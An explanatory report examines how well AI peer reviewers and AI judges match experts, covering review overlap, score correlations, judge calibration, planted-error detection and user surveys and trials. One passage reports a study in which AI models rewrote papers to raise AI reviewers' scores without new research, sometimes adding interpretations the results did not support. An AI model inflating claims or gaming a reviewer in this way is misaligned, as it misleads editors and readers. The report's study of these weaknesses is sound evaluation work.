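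Tone can affect the overall verdict without changing any of the three scores. One scientist described a request from GPT-5.2 as "harsh, but correct". A review full of such requests could score well on individual points and still be unpleasant to receive, or make an editor think a sound paper is unpublishable. The study didn't test how much any of these factors influenced the verdicts.

Scores for the criticisms in a review also don't measure what the reviewer missed. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 recently published articles and had four AI models review them. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst caught 17.0%. A reviewer that missed the planted flaw but made five sound criticisms would still get a perfect score under Kim and colleagues' method.

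### When the better average belongs to the worse review

Suppose reviewers A and B assess a trial of a migraine drug. The trial left out every patient who stopped taking the drug because of side effects, which may be the only reason the drug appears to work. Only reviewer B notices the omission.

| Criticisms | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully positive | 3 | 5, including the missing patients |
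| Correct but minor | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Share fully positive | 75% | 50% |

Review B is more useful to the authors than Review A, although A has the higher average. B contains more good criticisms, including the only warning that the main result may be false, and the same number of mistakes. Its average is lower only because it also includes four minor points. Without them, its share of good criticisms would have risen to 83%, but the authors would have learned slightly less.

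Counting the good criticisms instead of averaging them would put B ahead, but it would also reward a reviewer who lists every possible flaw. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the number of good criticisms, the number of wrong ones and whether the reviewer found the most serious flaw, which an expert must identify.

### Overlap between reviews

Paired comparisons of AI and human reviews don't measure how much the AI reviews overlap. Three AI reviews of a paper could each beat a human review while all raising the same problems. The overlap doesn't matter to an editor who needs only one review, but an editor who replaces three human reviewers with three AI ones may get little more than one review's worth of criticism.

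Kim and colleagues measured this overlap by comparing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs when the reviews came from two different AI reviewers, and in 3.4% when they came from two human reviewers.

The sixfold gap exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter. If two reviews make the same *n* points, each criticism matches one of the *n* criticisms in the other review, so the matching rate is 1/*n*. That is 25% for reviews with four criticisms and 11% for reviews with nine. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in a review gives about 0.9 matches per AI criticism and 0.3 per human one, closer to a threefold gap. The human rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 7.7%.

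Even so, extra AI reviewers added less than expected from their number. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, roughly as many as a second human did. If three AI reviewers had each found 27% independently, they would have found 61% together, but they found only 46%. Some of that shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because some problems are easier to spot than others.

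Kim and colleagues then used the 53 papers with a full set of reviews to work out what authors would receive from different panels of three.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Raised by only one reviewer and fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 AI | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

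Replacing one human with an AI reviewer lost none of these distinctive good criticisms and gave the authors less to read, but replacing all three humans lost more than half. The last column is a harsh measure of the all-AI panel, because a problem that two reviewers raise counts as zero instead of one, even though the author still learns about it. The limit of five criticisms also lowers the AI panel's totals. Still, the table shows that an AI reviewer can be a good third reviewer on a panel even if it loses to the best human in a direct comparison.

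### Overlap in real reviews

Real reviewers may use different AI models, write their own prompts and edit the results, which could make their reviews more varied than those in an experiment. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured overlap in the reviews that conferences and journals had actually received. An AI model extracted the criticisms and matched them. Gusev then divided the number of problems two reviews shared by the number in the review that raised fewer:

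overlap = shared problems / problems in the smaller set

At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. The number of criticisms per review hardly changed, but the number of new ones that a third review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. That is a substantial loss of variety for one year, though about three-quarters of the criticisms in a third review were still new.

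AI use probably explains part of the increase. In the 2026 and 2027 data, two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more if detection software had flagged both as AI-generated than if it had flagged neither. Similar wording doesn't seem to be the main reason, because having an AI model rewrite older human reviews raised their measured overlap by less than one point. But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI without being detected, and the software also flags many human reviews that AI has only polished, so the comparison can't establish how much of the increase AI caused.

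AI reviewers can also repeat themselves from one paper to the next. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. An editor who sees the question in every fifth review will learn to skip it, though a rater who sees it once may think it perceptive. Paired comparisons hide this repetition too, unless each rater judges many papers and researchers ask about it.

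The amount of overlap depends partly on how developers build the system. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a reviewer made of several AI agents that search the literature and question the submission in different ways on each run. This system scored 0.31 on a measure of variety between reviews, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01–0.02 for models trained to write reviews. Variety is useful only if the additional criticisms are good, so a test of several AI reviews together should have experts judge the points that each one adds.

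## Agreement with experts' scores, and AI judges in place of experts

Expert checks like those by Kim and colleagues take hundreds of hours. Scores are much cheaper to collect. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), running 23,652 AI reviews cost about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. If experts have already scored the same papers, researchers can check whether the AI's scores match the experts'. Researchers can also save money by having an AI judge, instead of an expert, choose between evaluations.

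### The Unjournal's ratings

The Unjournal pays specialists to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes the results. Most papers get two evaluators, who each write a critique and rate the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. A rating of 80 means the paper is better than 80% of the serious research the evaluator has seen in that area over the past three years.

In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro rate the same papers on the same criteria. The model got a single prompt for each paper, couldn't look anything up, and had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving its ratings. Forty-five papers had ratings from both GPT-5 Pro and the experts.

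GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' mean ratings, while two experts' ratings of the same paper had a correlation of 0.43. But a mean contains less noise than one expert's rating, so it is easier to match. The Spearman–Brown formula leads to a correction:

correlation with one expert = correlation with the mean × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*)

Here *k* is the average number of experts per paper (1.9) and *ρ* is the correlation between two experts. The corrected correlation for the overall rating is 0.44, almost the same as between two experts. Klotzbücher and colleagues published a corrected figure only for the overall rating, but the same formula gives estimates for the other criteria.

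| Criterion | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and the experts' mean | GPT-5 Pro and one expert | GPT-5 Pro's average difference from the experts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 | +9.6 |
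| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 | +6.1 |

On several criteria, GPT-5 Pro agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other, although Klotzbücher and colleagues treat agreement between experts as a ceiling that a model can't realistically exceed. This is possible because both experts' scores contain noise. If the correlation between two experts is *ρ*, an evaluator with no noise of its own could reach a correlation of √*ρ* with one expert, or 0.66 for the overall rating. GPT-5 Pro's correlation of 0.44 therefore suggests that it was about as good as a second expert, which is well short of the best possible result.

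Even that conclusion depends on the measure. Rank correlation uses only the order of the papers, while Pearson correlation also uses the distances between ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 between two experts but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' mean. GPT-5 Pro tended to give middling ratings to papers that the experts rated very high or very low. Shrinking every rating towards the middle by the same proportion wouldn't lower the Pearson correlation. GPT-5 Pro therefore probably failed to identify some of the papers that experts found exceptionally good or bad, which are the ones an editor most wants to find.

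The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation between two experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66. It's therefore plausible but not established that GPT-5 Pro matches a second expert. Some of the papers date from 2017, and The Unjournal posts its evaluations online, so the model may have seen discussions of them in training. Klotzbücher and colleagues also tested five other models, and those that could reason at length did better than the lightweight ones.

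Agreement on the problems in a paper varied more. For 14 papers, GPT-5.2 Pro listed the most important problems, and the researchers compared its list with one The Unjournal's managers had compiled from the experts' critiques. On some papers it raised nearly all the experts' concerns, but on others it missed important ones or raised problems that weren't on the managers' list.

These comparisons are rough, because GPT-5.2 Pro also decided which problems matched, and a match quality of 30% was enough to count. According to the study's online supplement, *Results*, a problem missing from the managers' list may still have appeared in an individual expert's critique. The researchers released these results before people had finished checking the matches.

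### Scoring proposals from their summaries

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994. Swedish law gives the public access to the applications and their scores. Six AI models scored each proposal five times on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence. The models were small enough for a funder to run on its own computers, which matters because applications are usually confidential.

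The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the experts' mean scores. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27b, reached 0.33, which is 53% of the 0.62 correlation between two expert panels. The paper's abstract gives this model's result as 56% of the correlation between reviewers, but the comparison is with the correlation between panels, and the conclusion gives 56% as the result for averaged scores from several models.

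Both percentages are very uncertain, because only 26 proposals had scores from two panels. The interval for the panels' correlation is 0.32 to 0.81, so 0.33 could be anywhere from two-fifths of that correlation to all of it. Individual reviewers probably agree less than panels do. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier studies in which the correlation between grant reviewers was often between 0.2 and 0.4, so Gemma may have been closer to a single reviewer than the headline result suggests.

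Gemma got its 0.33 from the titles and summaries alone, and giving the models the full proposals made no clear difference. Sandström and Thelwall therefore call the scores "pattern-based guesses" rather than meaningful evaluations. The models may have learned which topics and methods reviewers tend to favour.

### Right scores for the wrong reasons

A score guessed from a paper's summary can't reveal a flaw in the methods section, even if it closely matches experts' scores, but it may be good enough for initial screening. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses an AI model to pick out weak proposals, but rejects one without a full review only if two human experts also judge it weak. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that several models could use titles and abstracts to distinguish articles experts had recommended from other articles, but struggled to reproduce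 finer ratings. Scores alone don't give authors the sound reasons they need to improve a paper.

Experts can also reach the same score for different reasons. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) compared how two cybersecurity experts and two AI models rated 71 short explanations. The experts' written justifications varied more than the models', even when the experts gave the same rating. A model that matches the experts' rating may therefore have reasons that neither expert shares.

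An evaluation that differs from the experts' can also be better than theirs. For example, a 1997 study of the Swedish applications by Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. A model that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced the disparity, and a fairer model would have correlated less with them. An AI reviewer's agreement with experts also falls when it finds a fatal flaw they missed and rightly gives the paper a low score.

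An AI system and an expert can sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Salinas and colleagues point out that in law, two opposing answers can both be of high quality. When an AI system is judged by its correlation with experts' scores, every difference counts against it, whether it made a mistake, noticed something the experts missed or reasonably disagreed.

### When experts have to settle on one label

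In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to make experts' verdicts more consistent before asking an AI judge to reproduce them. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which builds such judges. They studied AI models' answers to questions about the news, asking whether the cited sources were good and the answers politically neutral.

Senior experts explained in interviews how they would judge such answers, and the researchers turned the explanations into written standards. Two other experts applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the resulting labels well, and tested it on items they had held back.

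| Question | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge against the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is it? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Does a state control the source? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does a biased answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

F1 combines two shares. For each label, *P* is the share of the judge's uses of it that are correct, and *R* is the share of the items with that label that the judge finds:

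F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The figures in the table are averages over the labels, weighted by how common each label is. Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67 and an F1 above 0.70. The experts narrowly missed the alpha target on political lean.

F1 and alpha have different scales, so an F1 higher than the alpha beside it doesn't mean that the judge was more dependable than the experts. If neutral and biased answers were equally common, an alpha of 0.72 would mean that the two experts agreed on 86% of answers. The senior expert had to side with one of them on the rest, so each expert would match the final label about 93% of the time on average. The judge matched it 86% of the time. This comparison favours the experts because their own verdicts helped to decide the label. A third expert who had no part in the labelling would be a fairer benchmark.

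Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge with two AI agents that wrote their own standards. The judge agreed with experts far more closely about which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79 against 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. But the agents saw neither the experts' standards nor their labels, so the test doesn't show how much of the judge's advantage came from adjusting it to the labels. The adjusted judge was less successful at rating how well a whole answer was sourced, where its correlation with the experts was only 0.37.

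The single label is a larger problem, because when two experts reasonably disagree about whether an answer is neutral, the judge learns only the verdict that prevailed. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that this "collapses ambiguity that may itself be substantively meaningful", and plan to mark contested cases in future. An AI judge of peer reviews would need the same change. Predicting that 60% of experts would prefer a review would be more useful than declaring it the winner.

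### AI judges prefer structure, and experts split

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, compared two ways of having an AI model analyse collections of documents about machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, while the other took the model through a series of steps, such as stating hidden assumptions, looking for what was missing and challenging its own conclusions.

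Claude Opus 4.6, as the judge, favoured the step-by-step version by 15.6% to 32.0%. Judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also favoured it, by somewhat less. Four experts then compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the step-by-step version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

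The step-by-step version's biggest lead with the AI judges was on making assumptions explicit. The experts who preferred the other version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. The paper attributes this difference to AI judges rewarding a text for making implicit things explicit, while experts want to learn something they didn't know. The scoring criteria didn't cause the AI judges' preference, because AI judges without any criteria still chose the step-by-step version 96.2% of the time.

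Four experts are too few to show which version experts in general prefer, but enough to rule out a preference as strong as the AI judges'. If each expert had a 96.2% chance of preferring the step-by-step version, the chance that at most one of the four would prefer it is about 1 in 5,000.

AI judges may favour peer reviews for the same reason. A review that spells out a paper's unstated assumptions can look perceptive to an AI judge even if it tells a specialist nothing new. This could partly explain GPT-5.5's near-unanimous preference for AI reviews at Harvard, although the three former editors also preferred them.

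AI judges can also be right about which side people prefer but badly wrong about how often they prefer it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a test of short stories in which a group of AI judges preferred the stories by a reasoning model 98.3% of the time, while people preferred them 58.0% of the time.

### More judges, same mistakes

Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers therefore seem to share tastes or errors that human reviewers don't. If every additional AI reviewer had the same correlations, the average score of *k* of them would have this correlation with human scores:

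0.15 × √(*k* / (1 + 0.49(*k* − 1)))

That is 0.18 for three AI reviewers, and never more than 0.21 however many there are.

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well scores predicted which papers ICLR 2026 accepted. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time when the scores came from human reviews, and 71% when they came from AI-generated reviews (ties count as half). Part of this gap probably arose because papers had about four reviews each and most reviews were human, so the human average usually contained more scores and probably had more influence on the decision.

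Shared tastes also make AI reviewers easier to manipulate. Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite 60 papers after reading an AI review of each, without new research. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper and raised scores from AI reviewers by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, and some of the others added interpretations that the results didn't support. The experiment tested only AI reviewers, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers' scores would have risen less.

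However, AI reviewers can rate the same papers differently. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six models rated the same 150 papers, and the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. The result of a test can therefore depend heavily on which model is the judge.

### Cases where AI judges tracked people

In some tests, an AI judge has agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early research in which strong AI judges matched human preferences between ordinary chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave very repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human scores, so consistent scores are not necessarily valid.

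*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) includes a blinded test in which five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

The 68% is better than it looks. If two experts agree on a share *a* of pairs, a judge that always sides with the prevailing expert opinion can expect to agree with one expert at most this often:

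½ + ½√(2*a* − 1)

When *a* is 58%, the limit is 70%. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

AI judges can also substitute for experts better than untrained people can. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two AI judges and paid crowd workers with experts who had rated summaries. Both AI judges agreed with the experts much more than the crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, the AI judges and the crowd workers all agreed with the experts less than they would have by chance.

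The largest of these tests, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), had a less favourable result. It collected more than 6,000 blinded comparisons of AI-written research ideas from 105 computer scientists. The best of 14 AI judges matched the scientists' overall preferences 72.56% of the time, and most scored below 70%. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't yet reliably reproduce expert preferences. Their standard may be too strict, because two researchers who judged the same pair of ideas agreed only 56.8% of the time, although that figure isn't strictly comparable with the 72.56%.

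The AI judges had particular trouble with feasibility, perhaps because they didn't notice when a plausible idea had a weak method. In TASTE, AI models also did worse than researchers at picking the preferred research proposals. AI judges seem to do better when the important qualities are visible in the text than when judging requires knowing what would work or what the field already knows. If so, they would be least dependable on the criticisms for which authors most need a specialist.

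### What calibration would have to show

Better instructions may not fix a poor judge. *Savaal* (2025) used software to optimise the prompt for a GPT-4o judge, but the judge's correlation with experts didn't improve. Newer models may respond better, but learning from human judgements seems more promising. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, one small model with preference training matched people's choices about three to five percentage points more often than a majority vote of eight AI judges without that training. In the study of summaries, simple classifiers that read the AI judges' internal activity reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60 with the experts on fluency, where the judges' stated scores had failed. So a judge may contain useful information that isn't reflected in its scores.

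To calibrate an AI judge for a preference test, researchers should have several experts make blinded choices on a random sample of the test's pairs. They can use some of these pairs to adjust the judge but must keep the rest for checking it. The judge should agree with an expert about as often as another expert does, both on the pairs where the expert-written evaluation won and on the others. If researchers measured agreement only across all pairs together, a judge that always chose the AI review could pass, as it would have at Harvard.

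The sample must include pairs of automated and expert-written evaluations, because a judge that ranks AI systems correctly against one another may still favour all of them over people, as the AI reviewers of physics proposals did. The judge's choices should also stay the same when researchers swap the order of the two texts, pad the shorter one or rewrite both in one style.

Researchers can use the sample to correct the judge's win rate too:

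corrected win rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge prefers the automated evaluation in 80% of 1,000 pairs. On a sample of 100 pairs, it does so in 82% and the experts do so in 60%. Subtracting this 22-point difference from 80% gives a corrected win rate of 58%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it saves work only if the judge usually agrees with the experts. If they disagree on 34 of the 100 pairs, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 11 points, slightly more than the 10 points from the experts' choices alone. If the judge preferred the automated evaluation in 66% of pairs and disagreed with the experts on only 10, the margin would be about 7 points. Reaching that margin with experts alone would take about 200 choices. These margins account for the sampling of pairs but not of experts. The calibration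 applies only to the judge and the systems in the sample, so a new version of either needs a new check.

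## Whether the preferred evaluation helps the people who use it

Even a perfectly calibrated AI judge would only predict which evaluation experts prefer. A preferred evaluation may not help anyone, as OpenAI's test of code critiques suggested. Researchers have to establish several further claims before they can conclude that a preferred evaluation is useful.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
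| Raters preferred the automated evaluation | A blinded paired comparison with enough raters |
| The raters could tell a good evaluation from a bad one | Raters who know the item and mark down evaluations with known faults |
| They valued what users need | The judgement of the people who will use the evaluation |
| Users would act on it | Records of what users changed |
| Acting on it would improve the work or the decision | A comparison with similar items, chosen at random, that had no automated evaluation |
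| The gain would survive routine use | Results from ordinary users over a long period |

The benefit can shrink at every step. If only a quarter of authors followed an automated review, and following it improved half of their papers, the review would improve about one paper in eight.

### Can raters tell good from bad?

The Harvard editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so a wrong criticism could have impressed them as much as a correct one. Researchers could check this by spoiling some reviews, for example by reversing a correct criticism or deleting the most important one. If raters liked the spoiled reviews as much as the originals, their preferences would be weak evidence of quality. The NeurIPS trial with padded reviews was a check of this kind, and the raters gave the padded versions higher marks.

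Researchers can also test an evaluation without relying on raters' taste, by planting errors in the item and checking whether the evaluation mentions them. Brian and colleagues did this with 15 AI models that reviewed reports of clinical trials. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, while 607 human reviewers had found about 27%, according to the Russian news report by Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. Two Claude models judged each review against a fixed answer key. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, came from the same developer as the judges, but a fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than asking which review is better.

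Geekweek's Polish report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* explains that the human figure comes from a 2008 study in which reviewers assessed three papers without knowing that they contained planted errors. Those papers may be in the models' training data, so Brian and colleagues also used trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the main comparison and up to 99% in the newer papers, so it is unlikely that it succeeded by remembering the older ones.

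The 27% is a weaker benchmark because it is 18 years old and the 2008 reviewers never saw the newer papers. They also had no special reason to look for errors, whereas a model might if its instructions mentioned them. Still, the gap is so large that the best models would probably remain well ahead in a somewhat fairer comparison.

A detection rate doesn't count false alarms. A reviewer who lists fifty possible errors will catch many real ones, but the author then has to check all fifty. The rate also depends on the errors and papers chosen. The system used at the AAAI-26 conference, like the best model in Hamroun's test, did much worse than Opus 5.5. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, it caught 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in how a paper presented its significance. It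 had caught 53% of the significance errors while working on that part of the review, but left some of them out of the final version.

AI reviewers did much worse on research proposals. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six applications to the EPSRC, a British public funder, and weakened them in 42 ways, such as inflating the budget or removing key staff. They made some of the changes to the funder's call for proposals, so that the application no longer fitted it. The AI reviewers used GPT-OSS-20B, a model small enough to run on a single secure machine, and caught 21.2% of the weaknesses.

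The AI reviewers caught 41% of the mismatches between a proposal and the call for proposals, but only 6% of the changes that made a proposal less clear. They never flagged the problem when Thorne and colleagues deleted the explanations of acronyms. Thorne and colleagues suggest that the model works out the missing meanings from context and so doesn't flag them. A human reader from another field may not be able to do that, so an AI reviewer can be a poor guide to what people will find confusing.

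The scores were also unreliable. Thorne and colleagues tried three setups. In the best one, which reviewed each proposal in sections, real differences between versions accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and the rest was noise from repeated runs. In the other two, real differences accounted for only 14% and 11%.

Human reviewers didn't look for the same planted weaknesses, so nobody knows whether they would have done better than 21.2%. The model was also far weaker than the leading models in the clinical trial study, though a funder with confidential applications may have to use a similar one.

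### What users want from a review

Thorne and colleagues also asked experienced grant reviewers to judge individual comments. These reviewers considered most of the AI's comments valid, but the AI focused on details of compliance, such as data protection and environmental sustainability. The people who wrote the human reviews had usually just confirmed that the ethical arrangements were adequate. A funder choosing between proposals mainly needs to know whether the research is worth paying for, so a long list of valid compliance points may be little help, though it might be useful to an applicant who is about to submit.

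The largest survey of users comes from AAAI-26, where all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote all its reviews in less than a day for less than $1 per paper. Its reviews were labelled as AI-generated and had no scores or recommendations.

Authors and committee members could then fill in a questionnaire about each review, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on six criteria and lower on three. The table shows the five largest leads and all three criteria on which the AI reviews did worse, averaged over everyone who answered.

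| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
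| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |

Written comments help explain the mixed result. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly, followed by nitpicking and then excessive length. The AI reviews seem to have raised more problems while giving people less help in deciding which ones mattered.

Of the committee members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed that the AI review raised important points the human reviews had omitted.

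Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. One reason may be that a long list of suggestions is more useful for revising a paper than for deciding whether to accept it. Another may be resentment, since human reviewers gave scores that could get a paper rejected and the AI gave none. Authors at NeurIPS rated favourable reviews well above unfavourable ones of similar quality. But resentment can't fully explain the preference, because authors of accepted papers also found the AI reviews more thorough.

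The overall averages are also hard to compare because committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. Suppose authors rated every review 0.3 points lower than committee members did. AI reviews would then appear to lead by about 0.11 points even if both groups thought the two kinds equally good. That is too small to explain the largest leads, but it is as large as the smallest difference in the table. The separate results for authors and committee members avoid this problem.

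### What the AAAI-26 survey can't show

The AI reviews were labelled, so respondents' answers combine their opinions of the reviews with their opinions of AI. Before the pilot, 57.8% of respondents had expected AI reviews to be useful, and afterwards 53.9% said they had been. Enthusiasts may have looked for reasons to approve of the reviews, while sceptics may have looked for mistakes. No group saw the reviews without labels, so nobody can calculate how much the labels raised or lowered the ratings.

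Respondents also chose whether to answer and which reviews to rate. Authors submitted 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so these covered at most 2.5% of the papers. If authors rated human reviews mainly when those reviews had annoyed them, the AI reviews would look better by comparison. The 5,834 responses make the averages precise, but the respondents may still be unrepresentative.

A conference that adopts AI reviews will probably label them, so reactions to the label will be part of their effect in practice. A labelled survey can therefore be a reasonable guide to how people will receive the reviews, although it is a poor guide to whether the text is better.

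### Why other authors preferred human reviews

In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) asked life scientists to compare an AI review of their paper with the human reviews they had already received from Review Commons, a service that reviews papers before they go to a journal. The 109 authors who gave ratings thought the human reviews were more critical, detailed, constructive and insightful, and better supported by evidence. They rated the two about equally on clarity and politeness.

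The Review Commons comparison was harder for the AI than the one at AAAI-26. Authors compared the AI's single review with all the human reports on their paper, usually three, whereas respondents to the AAAI-26 questionnaires rated one review at a time. Authors may have remembered mainly the most insightful human report. Review Commons also doesn't accept or reject papers, so its authors had less reason to resent their human reviewers.

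This survey wasn't blinded either, since the AI review was laid out as a tree of the paper's claims and the gaps in support for each. Two of the researchers founded qed, the company that made the AI system, and the third manages Review Commons. The result is unfavorable to qed, so a wish to promote the company is unlikely to explain it. Of the 408 people invited, 109 responded, and Lemberger and colleagues sensibly treat the ratings as a sign of general trends.

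They also asked authors how they would like to use AI reviews. The clear favourite was checking their own manuscripts before submission, followed by helping reviewers check their reports. Few wanted a journal that relied mainly on AI reviews, even with an editor in charge.

A paired comparison with an expert's review can't measure whether AI reviews help with the most popular of these uses, checking a draft. An author who does this the night before submission usually has no expert review, so the alternative is no review at all. An AI review could lose every comparison with an expert's and still catch an embarrassing mistake. It could also win the comparison but add nothing for an editor who already has three good reports.

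### Do people act on automated evaluations?

People can find an evaluation useful without changing anything because of it. At AAAI-26, 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. An AI review can't improve decisions unless it changes some of them, though it can reassure a committee member who already had the right opinion.

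The best evidence on what people do with automated evaluations comes from a randomised experiment at the ICLR 2025 conference. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that commented on human reviews of papers. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out parts of the paper they might have missed, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the researchers had chosen over two other models in a blinded preference test. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

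The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. Some of the selected reviews got none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. That comparison leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback. If none of those reviewers updated their reviews, the effect is still clear, but the difference falls from 17 percentage points to 13.

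| Outcome | Control group | Selected for AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review, on average | 7 | 21 |
| Words in the authors' reply | 807 | 855 |
| Words in the reviewer's response to the authors | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Reviewers who updated their reviews after getting feedback added 80 words on average, but most reviewers didn't update, so being selected for feedback added only 14 words to the average review. These increases were statistically significant. According to an automated count, reviewers adopted about 12,000 of almost 70,000 suggestions.

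Two AI researchers also compared original and updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version in 89 of 100 pairs. These pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. The result therefore shows how much the feedback helped when reviewers followed it, which most didn't do. The updated reviews were probably also longer, and length alone can impress raters, although padding had a much smaller effect in the NeurIPS trial.

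Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer replies as a sign of greater engagement. This is plausible because a specific criticism is easier to answer than a vague one. But a longer reply also takes more time to write, and the experiment didn't measure whether the discussion or the paper improved as a result.

Stanford Impact Labs, a funder, has also tried showing AI reports to people with a decision to make. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year and normally asks generalist reviewers to choose about 15 for closer study. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system of AI agents that analysed each proposal and then compared pairs of proposals more than a thousand times. The system ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, while the usual process cost about $3,000.

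The staff ran their 2025–2026 selection as usual, then showed the AI reports to the main decision makers before they settled the shortlist. According to Stanford Impact Labs, the reports informed decisions on borderline proposals and included considerations the reviewers had missed. The reports later helped the staff choose specialist reviewers and prepare interview questions.

Showing the reports late was a good idea because people had to form their own views first. If each decision maker had recorded a provisional shortlist before opening the reports, comparing it with the final one would show what changed. The published account doesn't include the number of decisions that changed. Some might have changed without AI too, since people often reconsider borderline cases.

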